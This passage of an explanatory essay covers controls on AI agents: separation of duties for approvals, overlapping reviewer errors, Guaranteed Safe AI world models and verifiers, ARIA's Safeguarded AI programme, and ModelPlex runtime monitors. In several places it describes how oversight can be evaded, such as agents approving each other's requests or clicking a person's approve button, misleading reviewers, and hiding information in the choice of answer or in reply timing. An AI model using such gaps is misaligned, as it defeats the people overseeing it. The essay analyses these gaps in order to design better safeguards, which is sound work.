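A program can check this rule as events arrive if the log contains the necessary facts. If the log records that someone clicked "approve" but not what they approved, the program cannot apply the rule.

The rule also permits things its author may not want. An approval given in January would allow a deletion in June, even though the object's contents may have changed by then. The author can add an expiry time or, as in *Agenra*, let each approval cover only one exact call.

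Software can also enforce who approves. Separation of duties, an old principle from accounting, requires that nobody control all of a sensitive process, so the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) discusses what happens when companies apply this to agents. If two agents can approve each other's requests, the process follows the rule, but the duties are no longer separate in practice. A company can require approvals to come from a person's account, but this only works if the agent cannot use that account. An agent that can control an engineer's web browser might be able to click the approve button itself.

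Requiring two reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they caught 6. Combining the two would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The mistakes of two engineers who consult the same AI tool about the same outdated wiki could overlap even more, and a monitor would still record approvals from two different people.

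The software also controls some of the reviewer's information. Hossain and colleagues' screen takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a trusted record of what the agent did, so the agent cannot misdescribe them. Its statement of the consequence depends on a monitor that detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and the reviewer will not be warned about violations the monitor misses. A designer could also limit the length and speed of an agent's explanations, since software can count words without understanding them. Hackenburg and Wagner's results suggest that this would make an agent less persuasive, but their limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

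The rules can apply to people too. Meta could require two approvals for any change that lets more employees see user data, and a verified permission engine could enforce this regardless of whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or a wiki. In March, a second person would then have had to approve the change suggested in the forum answer before more employees could see the data. This would have helped only if that person had checked the answer instead of just reading the same thread and agreeing.

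## Attempts to model more of the environment and to check the assumptions

A company can require two people to approve a change, but their approval does not establish what the change will do. To prove that an action is harmless, engineers need a mathematical description of the part of the world it affects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, 2024) proposed building such descriptions for advanced AI systems.

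Their design has three parts. The world model formally describes the AI system's surroundings and predicts the effects of the system's outputs. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and other people can check this evidence. In Jackson's terms, the safety specification corresponds to the requirement, and the world model states the environment assumptions mathematically.

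A hospital might let an AI agent order its medicines. A permission layer can enforce a rule about the agent's outputs, such as "order at most 500 doses a week". With a world model of deliveries, spoilage and patients' needs, the hospital could instead require proof that the chance of running out in any month stays below 0.1%. This proof would be more useful because patients care about whether medicines run out. But if a new disease doubles demand, the permission layer can still enforce the order limit, while the proof may no longer apply.

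Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" broadly. At its strongest, it means a proof that the system always meets the specification. It can also mean a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. All three are relative to the world model.

### Uncertainty about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At the lowest level, engineers have no world model, and their assumptions stay hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. The two middle levels describe causes and effects with probabilities. AI can write these descriptions, and human experts audit all of them at the higher of the two levels. Formal models that have been proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher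 still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Moon and Varshney's rule about file paths comes close to this, since nothing outside the computer affects whether a path starts with /work/.

A world model also has to represent what its builders don't know. Some of this uncertainty is Bayesian, meaning they can put a probability on each possibility. When they have no good basis for a probability, the uncertainty is Knightian, and the world model can list the possibilities so long as the verifier shows that the system is safe in every one. Moon and Varshney treated the AI model this way by letting it return any action.

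Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the proof would have to hold for every behaviour in the set. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do. They point out that an accurate and understandable formal model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

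(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. If each step takes a second, 10,000 steps last less than three hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators might approve an AI system for a limited period and verify it again before letting it continue. Engineers have to estimate ε by comparing the world model with the world, because the proof does not supply it.

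### Two critics and a reply

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, later wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer objections to the proposal, naming two critics in particular, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argues that no engineered system in physical use today comes with a proof of the kind these researchers want. Nobody can prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make smallpox or that a drone will never crash, although such proofs would be very valuable. When verification helps with a physical system, it usually covers only the software. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no design flaws that would make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.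 Dickson expects that guarantees for AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* is a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one method among several, but objects to overselling it. Even a small AI model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Researchers can prove things about a world model instead, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this doesn't remove the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing specific dangers and working out whether each could happen.

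Ammann largely agrees that the AI model's parameters are too complicated to reason about. The proposal does not require anyone to do so, because the verifier checks the system's outputs against the world model. Ammann also argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Engineers call a formal model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything the real system could do, and perhaps some things it could not. The argument for safety is then

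real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours ⊆ safe behaviours.

The verifier can prove the second part, but the first is a claim about the world, and most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can justify it.

DNA synthesis is a good test case because Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both discuss it. Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal for synthesis machines to prove their DNA safe would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that the prediction need not be precise. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair could let the virus in. Ammann accepts that this deliberately cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

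This answers Dickson's point about simulating a whole body, but the check would still need reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It would also cover only one kind of harm, so a virus that kills wheat might pass. Dalrymple and colleagues' own, more modest example is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is closer to an ordinary permission check, and it protects people only from the pathogens on its list.

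Ammann also limits the method to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit problems that depend on what particular people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection.

In these fields, the design could also limit what an untrusted AI tells the outside world. If the verifier requires a proof that a solution is both correct and the only one, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, so each reply carries at most one bit of information. If there were 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI could hide ten bits in its choice. This calculation doesn't count information the AI could convey through the timing of its replies.

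In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and complained that its advocates point to closed, well-understood fields when they argue that it is feasible, but to the dangers of powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had listed AI that can exploit human psychology among the dangers the approach addresses, but the proposed protection is to contain such an AI and let out only checked answers. That could work for a schedule or a circuit design, but it would not work for an adviser whose answers are arguments.

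Dickson's argument from the lack of examples is weaker now that AI can write proofs easily. But easier proof-writing mainly helps people prove that every modelled behaviour is safe. AI can also help people write world models and find gaps in them, as Ammann expects, though people can only learn through observation whether a world model includes everything that really happens.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

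The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop ways to provide these guarantees.

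ARIA has since changed most of this plan. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities, and because Dalrymple had expected to select no winner. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking formal models.

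ARIA then cancelled the second funding round for applications in the physical world, though teams from the first round can finish their work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the decision to rapid advances in AI, which had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In the language of verified perimeters, the plan had lost complete mediation, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to go through it.

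Ammann is now the programme's director, and Dalrymple is a technical advisor. *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann published in May 2026, sets out a new plan that concentrates first on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Power grids, supply chains and medical devices remain longer-term goals, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

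ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and international agreement on a gatekeeper looked unlikely, so the change does not show that the critics were right. Most of the new work will be on software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already accept that verification is useful. Their main doubt, about physical and social systems, will be tested less than ARIA first planned.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also funding ways to help people review both, including tools that look for hidden assumptions and surprising consequences.

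### A monitor derived from a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues also want engineers to compare the world model with reality while the system runs, and to switch to a safer backup when the two stop matching. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but thinks it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". It would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, but these guarantees depend on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. Fonseca and colleagues tested assumptions before anyone relied on the software, whereas a runtime monitor keeps testing them during use.

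*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses the difficulty of knowing what to check by deriving the checks from a formal model that engineers have already proved safe. The method is for cyber-physical systems, in which a computer controls a physical process. The safety proof applies to the real system only if that system behaves like the model.

Consider a self-driving car approaching a stopped lorry. Let d be the distance to the lorry in metres, and v the car's speed in metres per second. At least every half second, the controller chooses between holding its speed and braking. In the formal model, the brakes reduce the speed by 8 m/s every second, so the car needs v²/16 metres to stop. The controller may hold its speed only if

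d ≥ v/2 + v²/16,

where v/2 is the distance the car might cover before the next decision. If the test passes, the car will still have room to stop when the controller next decides. Engineers can repeat this argument for every decision and prove that a car that starts with enough room never hits the lorry. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to hold its speed.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The first, the controller monitor, checks that the formal model allows each decision. The real controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. If it decides to hold 20 m/s when the lorry is 30 metres away, the monitor makes the car brake instead.

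The model monitor checks the physics. After t seconds of braking, the formal model predicts a new speed v⁺ and a new distance d⁺:

v⁺ = v − 8t and d⁺ = d − vt + 4t², with 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5.

If the car starts braking at 20 m/s and 30 metres from the lorry, then half a second later it should be going at 16 m/s and be 21 metres away. When the measurements match, the formal model has a run from the first state to the second, so the second state is safe too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies these methods to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time with real measurements. The monitor has to allow some tolerance because no formal model matches the road perfectly.

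The third monitor, the prediction monitor, checks whether a limited departure from the formal model could make the next state unsafe before a decision takes effect. For example, if the engine might add up to 1 m/s of speed per second when it should hold steady, the car could reach 20.5 m/s before the next decision. It would then need about 36.4 metres to hold its speed, instead of 35.

Engineers could write these checks by hand, but mistakes are easy to make. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a formal model that sets a timer to zero at the start of each cycle. Someone might write a check that the measured timer is zero, although it has been running since then. ModelPlex instead starts with the exact condition that some run of the formal model could lead from the earlier measurements to the later ones. Checking this condition directly may involve loops and differential equations, which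 take too long to solve in a moving car. Before the car drives, a theorem prover therefore reduces the condition to simple arithmetic and proves that it holds whenever the arithmetic test passes.

Switching to a trusted backup is an older idea, known as the Simplex architecture. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds monitors that come with proofs and check the physics as well as the controller. Ammann describes another version, in which the main controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The verifier may then need to look only two steps ahead, which is much easier than proving that the main controller will be safe all day.

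### Alarms that come too late and quantities nobody measures

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 5 m/s each second. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from the lorry when it starts braking.

| Time after braking starts | Predicted speed | Actual speed | Predicted distance | Actual distance | v²/16 at the actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m | 30 m | 25 m |
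| 0.5 s | 16 m/s | 17.5 m/s | 21 m | 20.6 m | 19.1 m |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | 15 m/s | 14 m | 12.5 m | 14.1 m |

The model monitor detects the problem after half a second, because the car is going 1.5 m/s too fast. But on the wet road it needed 40 metres to stop. The backup action is to brake, which the car is already doing, and it hits the lorry at 10 m/s.

Simpler monitors would do even worse. A monitor that checked only for collisions would raise the alarm on impact. The proof relies on the car still having v²/16 metres left, but a monitor that checked this condition would not detect a problem until a full second had passed.

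A monitor can replace a bad decision before it reaches the brakes, but it can detect a departure from the expected physics only by its effects. Mitsch and Platzer therefore promise safety only if the real system stays within a known distance of the formal model, and that is another assumption about the environment.

The monitor also needs to track the right quantities. The later paper *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) deals with imprecise sensors and effects such as wheel slip. Sensors may not measure the quantities that determine whether the formal model is accurate, so the monitor has to infer them from other quantities over time. For example, the car has no sensor for the grip of the road ahead, so the monitor has to infer it from how quickly the car slows down.

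Imprecise sensors can hide evidence that the road is wet. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.75 m/s either way, and the distance readings are too coarse to help, a monitor that compares each reading with the previous one has to allow an error of up to 1.5 m/s. On the wet road, the readings might be 20, 17.5 and 15. The monitor predicts 16 from the first reading and 13.5 from the second. Both predictions are off by exactly 1.5, so both comparisons pass. The monitor can detect the wet road by comparing the third reading with the first, because the speed should have fallen to 12 by then and the permitted error is too small to explain a reading of 15. Monitors therefore need to keep a history of readings, and the car keeps moving while they collect it.

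An omission from the formal model is harder to detect. If the model contains only the car and the lorry, the monitor has no variable for a cyclist coming from a side street. The car's speed and its distance from the lorry match every prediction until the car hits the cyclist. A runtime monitor can detect something missing from the model only if the missing thing affects a quantity the model includes. Oil on the road would do this, because it changes how the car slows down.

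### Environments with people and unknown variables

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that for a self-driving car in city traffic at rush hour, it may be impossible to define every variable that matters. Verification has traditionally succeeded on systems such as device drivers, where engineers could let the environment do almost anything at a well-defined interface. A model that let other drivers do anything would include cars that swerve into the verified car for no reason, and the verifier would report too many unrealistic crashes to be useful.

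Engineers can instead use data to learn how people drive. Seshia and colleagues have done this with volunteers in driving simulators, but they warn that the results depend on the quality of the data and on which features of driving the engineers choose to record. They want a world model to represent the uncertainty in what is learned from the data, so that the verifier can account for it.

Seshia and colleagues also suggest choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs. A car cannot check that no driver is about to pull into its lane, but it can check that there is no vehicle beside it. The second assumption is stronger, because most drivers in the next lane will stay there, so a car that relies on it will have to slow down far more often than necessary. They accept this drawback because, although the system would ideally assume as little as possible, it may have to assume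 more to have something it can monitor.

They also suggest specifying how the whole car should behave, which is easier than specifying the part that recognises people. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object. The car still has to use its sensors to check this distance, so if the sensors miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, the check will pass even if the car is too close.

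### The price of caution

Engineers can make the car safe on wet roads by assuming weaker brakes from the start. The braking figures here are only illustrative, but the rest follows from the rule for holding speed.

| Weakest braking in the formal model | Clear road needed at 72 km/h | Top speed with 50 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s per second (dry road) | 35 m | 88 km/h |
| 5 m/s per second (wet road) | 50 m | 72 km/h |
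| 1 m/s per second (ice) | 210 m | 34 km/h |

The formal model that allows for ice covers all three roads, but it limits the car to 34 km/h on a dry summer day with 50 metres clear ahead, because the proof has to hold even if the road is icy. A company could add a thermometer and use this model only when the temperature is below 4°C. The car could then go faster in summer, but the proof would also assume that the thermometer works and that there is never ice on the road when it reads 4°C or more. The second assumption might be false on a shaded patch of road after a cold night.

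A more detailed formal model permits useful actions that a more cautious one forbids, but only by making more claims about the world, each of which could be wrong. Verification can establish what follows from either model, but the choice between them depends, for a car, on how often the roads are icy and how much people mind driving slowly.

The same problem arises when a person approves an agent's actions. In the most cautious formal model, the reviewer might approve anything, so having a reviewer doesn't help the proof, and the agent may request only actions that would be harmless if approved. To let the agent request dangerous but useful actions, such as deleting a broken environment, engineers have to add an assumption about the reviewer. They might assume that reviewers refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, a rate that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not reach even with the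 best screen.

A company could also monitor this claim by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and stopping the agent if reviewers approved too many of the fakes. Like the car's monitor, this would detect the problem only after a delay. With one fake among every 200 requests, a reviewer who has stopped reading could approve 199 real ones before the next test.
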